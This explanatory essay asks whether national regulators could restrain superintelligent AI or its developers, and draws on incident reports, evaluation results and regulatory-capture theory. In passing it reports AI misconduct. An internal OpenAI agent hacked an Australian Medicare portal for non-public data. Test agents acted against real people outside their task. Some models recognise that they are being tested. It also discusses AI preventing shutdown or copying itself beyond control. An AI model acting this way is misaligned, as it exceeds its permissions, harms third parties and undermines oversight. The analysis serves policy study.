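# Could National Regulation Restrain a Superintelligent AI? Law, Lobbying and Regulatory Capture

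## What would it mean for a national regulator to restrain a superintelligent AI?

A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several large AI companies are openly trying to build one, and lawyers, politicians and AI researchers disagree about whether governments could restrain such a system or the company that makes it. Some expect regulators to be outmatched, noting how much ordinary corporations already shape the rules that bind them. Others answer that the law binds even the richest firms, and that a state can compel people in ways no company can. Much of the disagreement depends on whom the regulator is supposed to restrain, and when.

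### What counts as a superintelligence

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) defines superintelligence in nearly the same way, as AI agents (programs that pursue goals on their own over many steps) that generally outperform humans in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities. The definition leaves open whether a system does this through speed, the number of minds working together or the quality of its thought, three forms that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished in 2014. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning a great many copies that cooperate. In that case, a regulator would be supervising something closer to a population than a machine.

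There is no agreement that any public system is superintelligent, and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, notes that the word "superintelligence" still usually refers to something hypothetical. But the best models of late 2026 are close enough to make the question practical. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, though it is still much worse than people at important parts of many tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried those two models and four others on tasks that the research group Epoch AI does itself, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

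No one knows how long this will last. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts think a superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is already speeding up the research that produces better AI.

The definition of superintelligence matters to a regulator because a rule applies only to what its wording covers, and American politicians now use the word in at least three ways. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella explains that the order gives the new term the old statutory meaning. That meaning covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that humans set, including a film recommender. Representative Ted Lieu of California responded that Congress would keep the term for models that are near or past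 a "high bar".

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of a bill from September 2026, defines it to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", any system that someone could easily modify to do so, and any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching humans across a broad range of tasks is a much weaker requirement than beating them at nearly everything. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that on the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said the company's new model, Astra, might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. A prosecutor could quote that remark to argue that the ban already covered a product on sale.

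### What a regulatory system consists of

Regulation means binding rules that a public authority makes for private conduct, and the work of getting people to follow them. A legislature passes a statute, which usually states general duties and leaves the detail to an agency. The agency writes the detailed rules, grants permissions, sends inspectors and opens cases. Courts decide whether a company broke the rules and whether the agency stayed within its statute, and they also hear suits from people whom the company has harmed. All of these bodies can rely on officers who may enter a building, seize equipment and arrest people. This is police power in the ordinary sense, though American constitutional lawyers use the phrase more widely, for the states' general authority to legislate for health and safety. Even if an agency is timid, a court may still act on a private suit, or a legislature may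 replace the agency.

The European Union counts as a regulatory system for this purpose, although it is not a nation. Its regulations directly bind companies in every member state, and the European Commission can impose fines. National police still carry out arrests and seizures.

The tools differ in when they act and in how much the agency has to know beforehand:

- A licence makes permission a condition of starting, so the applicant has to show that the activity is acceptable.
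- Disclosure duties oblige a company to report such things as test results and accidents. They are worth about as much as the reports are honest.
- Inspections let officials check for themselves.
- Fines and liability work through anticipation: a company that expects to pay for harm, to the state in one case and to the victim in the other, has a reason to prevent it.
- An order to stop comes from an agency or a court, and officers can enforce it if the company refuses.

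Fines and liability work only if someone is still able to pay and someone is still able to collect after the harm. That is usually true after a chemical spill but much less certain after the disasters people fear from a superintelligence, which is why proposals in this area rely heavily on licences, inspections and orders to stop.

Current federal restraints in the United States are mild. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before their public release, but developers take part voluntarily (Fortune, 2026). A bill from Sanders and Casar would be much stricter, pausing advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules and set up model reviews. The agency would monitor the most capable systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous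 capabilities, such as subverting a shutdown command. A person who broke the ban would risk up to 20 years in prison, and a company would risk forced dissolution, or the "corporate death penalty".

### Three targets

Talk of "restraining superintelligence" slides between three targets, and an argument that works for one of them can fail for another.

The most familiar target of regulation is the company that builds the AI. It has a registered address, bank accounts, directors whom a court can summon and employees who can refuse an instruction or report a crime. It also wants things the state can withhold, above all permission to trade. Nearly all the evidence about lobbying and enforcement concerns companies of this kind.

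People might also use an AI to gain power. They could be the developer's own executives, a customer, a thief with a stolen copy, or government officials. Kolt describes companies that could direct AI agents to enforce some laws and neglect others to suit their business, and authoritarian governments that could use agents to stifle dissent. Misuse by a government complicates the whole debate because the state is then the source of the danger, and any restraint has to come from its courts, legislature or voters, or from other countries.

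In both of Kolt's examples, humans still control the AI. An AI acting for itself would pursue ends that neither its developer nor its user had chosen, and they might be unable to stop it. Nobody can sue or prosecute it because it has no legal personhood, even though, according to Kolt, it would in practice either comply with the law or break it. Kolt points out that California's and New York's statutes on frontier models already refer to models engaging in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. The duties in those statutes still fall on developers.

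A court victory over a rich company is good evidence that law can restrain companies that build AI. It is weak evidence that law can restrain someone plotting harm with a stolen model, and weaker still for a system that has copied itself out of its builder's control. Conversely, even if nobody could arrest a superintelligence, someone might have been able to stop the company from training it.

### Before and after

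Before a superintelligence exists, restraint means stopping its development or attaching conditions to that development. The regulator has to restrain only companies and people at this stage, though very capable AI may be helping them. Once the superintelligence exists, restraint means governing what it does or what people do with it, so the regulator may have to restrain the system itself as well as the companies and people.

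Restraint comes afterwards if the system already exists, even if it has not been released. A developer may use a finished model inside the company for months before release, which is known as internal deployment. The American review in the month before release would therefore count as restraint afterwards, because a superintelligence under review would already be running in its developer's data centre. Sanders and Casar cover both stages by forbidding development and deployment and by having the new agency "supervise the destruction" of any superintelligence, which makes sense only if the ban has already failed.

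LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk* collects some of the older positions on restraining AI development before a superintelligent AI exists. McGinnis argued in 2010 that governments should fund safe projects rather than try to regulate AGI development, partly because AGI research could be done in a garage, while nuclear weapons need a large infrastructure that others can detect. Scherer was more hopeful in 2015, because large corporations and governments were becoming more prominent in AI research, which made it easier to regulate. Events have favoured Scherer, at least for the first project to reach superintelligence, because the companies at the frontier are now large and conspicuous. Kaushal and Nolan objected, also in 2015, that rules on development give a speed advantage to any project willing to skirt them, and their objection has held up better than McGinnis's garage argument.

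Timing is a further difficulty. Goertzel and Pitt suggested in 2012 that politicians might act only after an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that made the possibility of AGI obvious to everyone, and that human-level AI might then arrive before governments could negotiate a treaty. If they were right, there could be only a short period when restraint is politically possible and not yet too late.

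### Four conditions

A factory inspectorate, for example, might enforce a rule that every power press must have a guard. To restrain a factory owner, it needs four things.

To restrain a superintelligent AI, a national regulator would need the same four things it needs to restrain a factory owner. It must know what the actor is doing, which a factory inspector can learn by looking at the press, reading the accident book and talking to the workers. It must be willing to act, even if the owner employs half the town and dines with the minister. It must be able to compel compliance, so that if the owner ignores a notice, a court can order the press to stop and an officer can cut off its electricity. It must also have legal authority over the actor. If the owner ships the presses to another country, the inspector has no authority over them there, even with good evidence and a firm minister.

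An inspectorate will fail unless it meets all four of these conditions. AI makes each one harder to meet, though how much harder depends on the target.

A regulator would have difficulty finding out what even public AI systems can do. Nobody can tell what a model is capable of by inspecting it, so evaluators give it tasks and see how far it gets. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, examined the abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these abilities are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. An agency that wanted to license models by capability would need such measurements, including for models that a company uses only internally.

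Regulatory capture can weaken a regulator's will to act. It occurs when a regulated industry steers regulation towards its own interest and away from the public's. Bribery is the crude form, and probably not the most important one. Officials may depend on the industry for information, hope to work in it later, or come to see problems as its engineers see them. Capture can also limit a regulator's means. An industry with influence over the legislature can keep the agency's staff small and its legal powers narrow, leaving even a determined director with little to work with. Kolt connects this literature directly to AI, arguing that a system that helps to write or enforce the rules for its own conduct would raise the problem of capture again, with the AI in the place of the industry.

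A national regulator seems to have enough power and reach as long as its target is a company with offices and data centres inside the country. This seems much less likely if copies of the system run abroad, or if the system can prevent people from switching it off.

Whether a regulator restrains a superintelligent AI also depends on how much failure is acceptable. Factory inspectorates count as a success, although presses still crush hands every year, because they make accidents rarer and the country survives the ones that remain. Someone who thinks losing control of a single superintelligence could be irreversible will not accept that standard, and much of the pessimism about regulators comes from requiring that they never fail.

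### The two positions

The argument that regulators would be outmatched starts with the influence companies already have over them. Agencies learn much of what they know from the firms they oversee, pay their experts less, and answer to politicians whom those firms lobby. Corporations have bent rules in their favour using only human staff. A company with a superintelligence would have better lawyers, strategists and lobbyists than any government. An AI acting for itself would have the same advantages, and regulators would have no bank account to fine or director to imprison. Some people building these systems share the worry. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field, Giella reports.

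Defenders of state power reply that regulators have never needed to be cleverer than those they regulate. Judges bind litigants who could out-argue them. Rich companies pay fines and obey injunctions because the state runs the courts that enforce their contracts and commands the police who can close their buildings. An AI needs chips, electricity and a building to house them, all of which fall under some state's jurisdiction. Above all, the state can act early, when it has to restrain only a company.

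These positions conflict less than their holders tend to assume, because the pessimists are mostly thinking of the time after a superintelligence exists and the defenders of the time before. They do conflict over a company that has finished such a system and is using it internally without any official knowing. Courts still have power over the company's directors, but the directors may already be getting better advice than the government.

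## Why might regulators be unable to restrain the most capable AI developers?

AI developers already know far more about their systems than regulators do. They also work faster, have more money and sell things that governments badly want. A company that secretly ran a superintelligence would have these advantages to an extreme degree. The advantages don't depend on lobbying, so even an incorruptible agency would face them.

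### What officials can find out

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on accounts from more than two dozen people who knew of the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale, and have struggled to control them in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to use future frontier models only internally. That would prevent customers from misusing the models, but it would also eliminate the public release, when outsiders usually get to examine them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

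These sources are anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But stronger unreleased models do exist. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

Governments may also learn of AI incidents late, even when their own systems are affected. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health body, it hacked into a Medicare statistics portal belonging to another agency, Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach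 by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there noticed the message a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

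About 92 days passed between the breach and the news reaching the prime minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the incident, then at least 29 more to tell Australia. The news then spent nine days inside the Australian government before it reached the prime minister's office. A law requiring prompt incident reports could have shortened the 29 days but not the 54, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. Shortening the 54 would have required a duty to monitor agents while they run.

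Regulators nearly always know less than the firms they regulate, and legislatures have long dealt with this by requiring firms to disclose information, allowing inspections and protecting whistleblowers. Britain has done little of this for frontier AI. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including no mandatory incident reporting, no statutory power to access models and inadequate protection for whistleblowers. Parliament could fill all three. If two dozen insiders will talk to a journalist, some would presumably use a protected official channel too. Disclosure rules do little about the harder problem, which is what the developer does not know about its own model.

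### How fast the rules arrive

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its text set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models, more than five years after the proposal. The original proposal had no chapter on these models because ChatGPT would not be released for another year and a half. California moved faster. A legislator introduced its frontier AI bill in January 2025, and the duties applied from January 2026.

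Model generations now come within months of each other. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. By November, two OpenAI models had broken into a much better defended network, where OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt.

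Britain's AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. At a doubling every five months, task length would grow about fivefold in the year California needed and about 28-fold in two years. The trend is too unreliable to extrapolate over the EU's five years.

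Politics can add further delay. Australia plans AI safety legislation for 2027, the year after the Medicare breach. In late September 2026, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

Laws that are slow to pass can still restrain developers in time. A general duty to prevent harm, which the Commons committee recommends, does not go out of date with each new model. A licensing law goes further, because developers may not proceed without approval, so a slow agency holds them up.

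The executive branch can also act much faster than a legislature. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* recounts how the US Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's main office for testing frontier models, and it seems to have tested the Anthropic model only days before it went offline. The government did quickly halt a leading developer's best products, but it doesn't seem to have based that decision on the evidence. According to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle among people with influence over the president, and CAISI's evaluations had little effect on it.

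IFP, a Washington think tank that wants more money for CAISI, describes a similarly rushed response when Mythos first appeared. The White House set up a task force and financial officials called bank chiefs into an impromptu meeting, despite more than a year of warnings that such a model was coming.

### Money and staff

Transformer reports that CAISI had about $15 million for 2026, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. AISI says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its funding is almost six times CAISI's, and Transformer reports that its staff is more than three times as large. The European Commission announced in 2024 that its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, would employ more than 140 people.

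A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion would take in the equivalent of CAISI's annual budget in under three hours and AISI's in well under a day.

Congress may do a little about this. A House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for the American centre from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

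The companies can also outbid any government for staff, since they can offer shares and the civil service can't. Some researchers take public jobs anyway. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, once led alignment work at OpenAI. The centre's worst recent loss, which had little to do with pay, came in April 2026, when the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as its director.

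Regulators can examine AI systems with far less money than developers spend building them, much as tax inspectors and auditors do with the companies they check. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, but none that CAISI found. This may be because a modest budget is enough for real scrutiny and a tiny one isn't, but the evidence is only suggestive, since AISI also has better connections across its government.

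Scrutiny of AI models may be getting more expensive. AISI warned in July that cheap tests can understate a model's cyber abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported. A legislature could pass that cost on to the developers. Drug companies already pay fees that fund much of the American regulator's reviews of their products. A draft American bill would similarly require frontier developers to hire a licensed auditor, but not to follow the auditor's recommendations.

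### Needing the companies

Even a government with good information and enough staff may not want to use its powers. The Commons committee, which itself wants much stricter rules, cites estimates that AI could raise British productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year, worth up to £38 billion in extra annual output. Governments also want the models for defence. IFP complains that the US agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release, and so lacked a tool that attackers might soon have. A developer's home country also collects tax on its profits and its employees' wages. A minister who shuts a developer down loses these benefits immediately and publicly, and few voters will give the minister credit for a disaster that didn't happen.

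After the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's models, the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff, two of the most powerful people in the administration, pressed the department to work with the company on restoring access. Transformer doesn't establish why. They may have wanted the models for the government or for business, or thought the block was a mistake.

The episode also counts against the dependence argument, because the government blocked models that its own agencies wanted. Developers also need governments for export permission, electricity connections and a home market. As long as several firms sell comparable models, a state that depends on AI can punish one firm and buy from another.

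Countries with no frontier developer of their own are in a weaker position. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that firms headquartered in the United States and China make most of the advanced models, which puts those firms beyond British jurisdiction. Britain could refuse their products but not close their laboratories, and refusing will get harder as hospitals and ministries come to rely on the models.

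### American courts and agency powers

In the United States, an agency must also persuade judges that it has the authority to act. Brookings' *As technology races forward* (2024) argues that the Supreme Court has weakened the agencies at the worst possible time. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it overturned *Chevron*, a forty-year-old precedent under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of a vague statute. Judges now decide for themselves what such statutes mean.

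Suppose the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, tried to use its broad statute to stop a company from training a dangerous model. The company would sue, arguing that Congress had never clearly given the commission authority over so large a question. The judge would not have to defer to the commission's reading of the statute.

Brookings overstates the problem when it concludes that the Court has passed front-line decisions about AI to the companies. The rulings weaken agencies that rely on old or vague statutes, but Congress can still write a clear new one. The bill from Sanders and Casar would create an agency with express powers over advanced AI. State legislatures can act as well. *Loper Bright* can sometimes even help supporters of stricter regulation, because courts no longer have to accept an agency's lenient reading of a statute. The main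 obstacle is Congress, which struggles to pass a budget. Brookings doubts that Congress will manage legislation this complicated, and so far it has not.

### When a penalty deters

The usual way to work out whether a fine deters goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who set it out for crime in general in 1968. A company that is thinking of breaking a rule compares its gain, G, with the penalty it expects. If it faces a fine F with probability p, the expected penalty is p times F, and the fine deters only if

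p × F > G.

If fines are capped at 3% of turnover, roughly the EU's ceiling for developers of general-purpose models, the developer with a turnover of $50 billion can be fined at most $1.5 billion, or eleven days' turnover. Even the certainty of that fine would not deter a violation that earns the company more. If skipping the required safety tests lets it beat a rival to market and earn an extra $3 billion, it still gains $1.5 billion after paying the maximum fine.

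Banning a company from a market can deter it more than a fine alone. If the regulator can also ban the company for two years from a market where it makes $3 billion a year in profit, the total penalty rises to $7.5 billion. A violation that gains the company $3 billion then becomes unprofitable on average once the chance of punishment exceeds 40%.

| Penalty | Deters gains below, if punishment is certain | If the chance is 40% | If the chance is 5% |
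|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $600 million | $75 million |
| Fine plus two-year exclusion | $7.5 billion | $3 billion | $375 million |

The threat of exclusion is only as credible as the government's willingness to do without the product, so dependence on the product weakens the threat.

Personal liability makes executives weigh penalties against their own gains. Shareholders bear a corporate fine, while the executive who ordered the early launch may keep the bonus. Suppose that executive stands to make $20 million from the launch and would give up $500 million to stay out of prison. A 5% chance of conviction then has an expected cost of $25 million, which is enough to deter the executive, even though a 5% chance of the company's own penalties would fall far short of offsetting its $3 billion gain. The company also cannot serve the sentence for the executive. However,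 criminal cases require stronger proof, so the probability of punishment will usually be lower for prison than for a fine.

Developers can also use contracts to reduce the penalty they face. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, argues that British law leaves developers far too free to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems.

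The formula leaves out some things that favour the regulator. Companies fear losing customers and staff as well as money, and a court that orders a model's withdrawal can take away part of the gain. But p, the chance of punishment, depends on detection. Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI's own email, and when only the offender knows of an offence, the offender largely controls the chance of punishment. The formula also depends on G, the gain, as the company sees it. Nothing in the table will deter an executive who believes that the first superintelligence will be worth trillions, whether or not the belief is true. No fine the regulator could collect would be large enough to restrain that person, so it would have to prevent the training run.

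### Two kinds of pessimism

The Garrison Center's *Regulatory Capture Won’t Stop the Singularity*, a libertarian commentary from 2023, argues that if AI is going to surpass humanity, it will do so whatever governments do. According to the commentary, some regimes would ignore a global framework and others would secretly evade it, while regulation would be very effective only at protecting big players such as OpenAI from competition. It recommends accepting the consequences, which it says might be pleasant.

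The Washington Examiner's *Becoming ungovernable* (2023) makes a milder case from the same side of politics. It argues that regulators cannot foresee most of what AI will do, and that politicians will tend to prioritise whatever keeps them and their supporters in place. It favours rules for particular uses of AI over rules for the technology itself.

Some people concerned about AI safety think regulation is necessary but may come too late. The two parliamentary committees roughly share this view. Both say that AI is moving faster than government and call for new law. Some of the insiders in Mills's account go further and want companies to stop training new models.

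Libertarians who share the Garrison Center's outlook expect early, strict rules to fail as surely as late, weak ones, so they think nothing is lost by waiting. People concerned with AI safety see delay as the main danger. Evidence that a regulator was slow or understaffed therefore supports acting sooner at least as well as it supports giving up on regulation.

The libertarian argument also does not show that nothing can stop AI from surpassing humanity. If licensing can keep small competitors from building advanced AI, then governments have the power to stop companies from building it, though regulatory capture may well leave them without the will to use that power against the largest ones.

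### What public evaluators have managed to test

Some officials already test frontier models, which is the best answer to the claim that officials cannot understand them. By April 2026 AISI had tested more than 30 models, according to a parliamentary answer by Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. AISI's most demanding published test so far is Zero Energy, the simulated company network that OpenAI's models broke into in November.

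AISI spent five months building and securing the network with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, it contained no deliberately planted weakness for a model to find. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of about 15 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

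The test was easier for the models than a real attack would be. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Even so, AISI, a public body, understood frontier AI well enough to measure a dangerous ability in a model before its release, and its results supported OpenAI's own rating of that ability as "Critical".

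The test also shows how quickly such measurements become outdated. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". The test took five months to build, but the next strong models passed it on the first try, so AISI must now build a harder one to tell them apart. Some models can also pick up signs that they are being tested, which makes a good result harder to trust.

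Evaluators can also cause accidents. In August, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened. It resumed most of the work around the start of October.

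AISI can test unreleased models only if the companies consent. It had the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, with the safeguards off, and only OpenAI could have supplied it in that form. In 2024 a different Commons committee said it was concerned by suggestions that the institute could not get unreleased models that companies had agreed to share, Computer Weekly reported. Access has improved since then, but it is still voluntary. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stresses that AISI is not a regulator, and that goodwill does not guarantee early access or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

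In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says that it does not seek to mandate requirements and hopes to develop good practice with the industry. It also says that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

The American centre has even less independence. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer, and neither the federal government nor the companies are legally required to act on its findings. In Britain, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra within days of AISI's tests and assigned the "Critical" rating itself. No British authority had the power to delay the launch, even if AISI had objected.

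## How do companies come to shape the rules that bind them?

Secrecy, speed and money would hamper a regulator even if no company tried to influence it. Companies do try, and economists and political scientists have argued for sixty years about why they often succeed. Their success is odd in a democracy, where the public can outvote any industry.

### Why small groups out-organise large ones

Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest will not necessarily act on it, even if they are all rational and would all gain. Someone who benefits from a campaign whether or not they paid for it has a reason to let others pay. Large groups therefore stay unorganised unless something forces their members to contribute, as compulsory union membership does, or contributors get a separate reward. A small group may organise without either, because one member's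 share of the gain can be large enough to justify the expense.

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist Stigler estimated that American oil import quotas cost the public $5 billion or more a year in higher prices, and thought the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. The higher prices cost each of roughly 200 million Americans about $25 a year.

Now suppose that a $10 million campaign for or against the quotas would change their chance of survival by ten percentage points. A campaign against them would be worth $500 million to consumers as a group, who could fund it with five cents each. But each consumer would get the expected saving of $2.50 if the others paid, and a single contribution would make no noticeable difference. An oil company that receives a tenth of the industry's gain has $250 million at stake. A campaign for the quotas is worth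 $25 million to that company, so it would pay the whole $10 million itself.

The smaller oil companies then benefit without paying, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The big company will also spend less than would be best for the industry. If another $10 million would add only three percentage points, the industry would gain $75 million, but the big company would not spend the money because its share would be only $7.5 million.

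Frontier AI looks like a good case for Olson's theory, with a handful of developers on one side and everyone else on the other. The dangers of superintelligence change the calculation less than one would expect. A member of the public could lose far more than $25, but on Olson's reasoning, even a person whose life is at risk does better if somebody else does the campaigning.

The theory does predict less public organisation than exists. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a 2014 book on capture, Moss and Carpenter cite case studies by the political scientist Gunnar Trumbull. He found that consumers organise far more readily than Olson's followers believe, and that consumers' legitimacy gives them influence. Olson accepted that altruists might act for a large group, but thought this seldom mattered in practice.

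### What industries buy and what politicians keep back

Stigler treated regulation as something industries demand and politicians supply. An industry may want a subsidy, but it often prefers rules that keep out new competitors, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. An industry may also want the state to fix prices or hold back rival products.

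Politicians need votes and resources in return for the favours they grant industries. If a legislator refuses ten large industries, all ten will finance a replacement, while the voters who benefited from each refusal barely notice.

Stigler concluded more than his evidence supported. He looked at the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks and wanted low limits. The limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, and where rail journeys were longer and railways faced less competition from trucks. But they were also looser where the roads were better, as one would expect if officials were simply protecting the roads. The three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. From this and some weaker results on occupational licensing, Stigler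 concluded that industries acquire regulation "as a rule". A sympathetic reassessment in ProMarket, a magazine published by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, puts overclaiming first among the faults of Stigler's article.

Stigler's colleague Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, explained why an industry rarely gets everything it wants. His regulator cares only about political support and tries to maximise

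M = n × f − (N − n) × h.

Here N is the number of voters and n is the number who gain from a policy. The chance that a winner supports the regulator is f, and the chance that a loser opposes the regulator is h. f rises at a slowing rate as the favours to winners grow, and h rises at an increasing rate as the burdens on losers grow.

In an invented example, a product costs $10 to make and sells 30 − P million units at a price of P dollars. A cartel would charge $20, where profits peak at $100 million. Raising the price from $10 to $11 gives the producers $19 million and costs consumers $19.5 million. Raising it from $19 to $20 gives the producers only another $1 million and still costs consumers $10.5 million. A regulator who weighs the producers' gratitude against the consumers' anger will therefore set the price below $20, so the public pays less than it would under a cartel even if the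 regulator has no public spirit.

How much an industry gains from regulation depends on how well people can see what they are losing. Drivers notice the price of petrol, but few people would notice that a weaker testing rule had made a disaster slightly more likely. The probability that the losers oppose the policy, which Peltzman calls h, would therefore stay low. The industry can also spend money to lower it further by persuading them that the policy is good for them.

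### Five channels of influence

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines the channels AI companies use to influence policy in the United States. It draws on 17 interviews from January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, including a few in Europe. Its examples show how the general mechanisms work in AI.

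Campaign money is the most familiar channel, though Moss and Carpenter think unspoken understandings are much more common in the United States than outright purchases of favours. Money can also work as a threat, and so influence legislators who never receive any. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said it would support candidates who shared its views and oppose those who "aim to kill America's advanced technological future". One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this to mean the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI.

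The revolving door is the movement of staff between government and industry. Officials who hope for a job in the industry have a reason to be agreeable to it while in office, and when they leave, they take their contacts and their knowledge of how the rules were made to their new employer. Two interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of technology companies. He co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. Another interviewee recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had moved to Microsoft, which became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. The interviewees disagreed about how much the revolving door had mattered so far, but several expected more such moves once there were rules to interpret.

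Experts mentioned the industry's control of information more than anything else. In 15 of the 17 interviews, they pointed to agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider. For example, companies told officials that regulation would make America lose its race with China, or offered their own voluntary commitments as the natural starting point for law. In nine interviews, experts mentioned companies withholding facts about AI systems or releasing them selectively. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue in the "technical weeds", where they have all the statistics and an official who argues on their terms will probably lose.

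This kind of influence is hard to distinguish from honest help. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose work Moss and Carpenter summarise, showed that in a complex field even a devoted regulator may end up favouring the industry, because only the industry has the necessary information. The outcome may still be better for the public than either a ban or no regulation.

Officials may also come to share the industry's outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. Kwak argued that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had convinced regulators that deregulation was good for the public. According to Kwak, as quoted in ProMarket, regulators tend to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) admits that cultural capture is very hard to prove,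 since every decision has several possible causes and nobody collects data on whose children go to school together. An official who favors deregulation might also simply believe in free markets.

In seven of Wei and colleagues' interviews, experts worried about the status of AI companies' executives and engineers. One said politicians like to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Nobody suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry as bank supervisors had with the banks, but the United States had hardly any AI regulators in early 2024.

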